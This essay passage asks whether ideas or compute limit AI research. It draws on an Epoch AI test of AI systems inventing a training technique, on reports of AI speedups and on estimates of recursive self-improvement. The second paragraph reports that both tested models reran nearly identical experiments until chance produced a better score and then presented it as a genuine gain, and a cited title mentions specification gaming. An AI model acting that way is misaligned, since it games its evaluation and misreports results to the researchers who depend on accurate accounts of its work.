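Giving an AI system plenty of compute and asking it for a new idea directly tests whether ideas or compute are the bottleneck. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a better technique for further training an existing language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither system had seen, in which a language model learns from its own past mistakes.

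On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown, the figure was 15 percent. The method also seemed to copy older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then reported the improvement as if it were real.

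These systems weren't short of compute. If the chips were H100s, 3,000 hours would provide about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, over 400 times the limit for a small-scale experiment. Newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, did better but still fell short. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results. So knowing the idea wasn't enough either, which fits Sutskever's point that a correct idea can fail at first because of a bug.

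The test covers only one invention, and AI systems do much better on tasks with quick, clear feedback. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the previous best result in a contest to train a small image network quickly on one A100. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made chip code used in protein prediction over 15 percent faster than the best human version. Expert engineers said the AI's strategy was similar to that of the best humans, but that it executed the strategy better. The same article counts Muon, which people invented, as a deeper kind of improvement.

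Anthropic similarly says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. If that is right, AI systems currently help more with testing and refining ideas than with producing landmark ones. They would then increase the demand for experiments before they ease the shortage of ideas.

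This may change soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities made research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents were launched. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, but they think the figure has been rising.

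### Were the early inventions the easy ones?

The inventions of 2014 to 2017 may be a poor guide to the next ones, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to computer chips, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research. The rise in published development costs fits this pattern but doesn't prove it.

Recent gains also look smaller. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests at 10^15 FLOP, replacing the LSTM with a modern transformer cut the compute needed about sixfold, while careful studies of Muon found a gain of around 1.4 times over AdamW. Smaller gains take more runs to detect, and SwiGLU lowers a small model's loss only about a fifth as much as a twofold gain would. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an effect one fifth the size takes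 about 25 times as many. Together with screening, these runs could leave a laboratory short of compute even if it never needed a large experiment.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, however, is a recent advance that brought a very large gain, and it became practical only once there were strong models to start from. The view that easy ideas are running out doesn't account for ideas that become easier to find as models improve. Small experiments in 2015 would not have helped find such ideas, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips today would already have the large model it needed.
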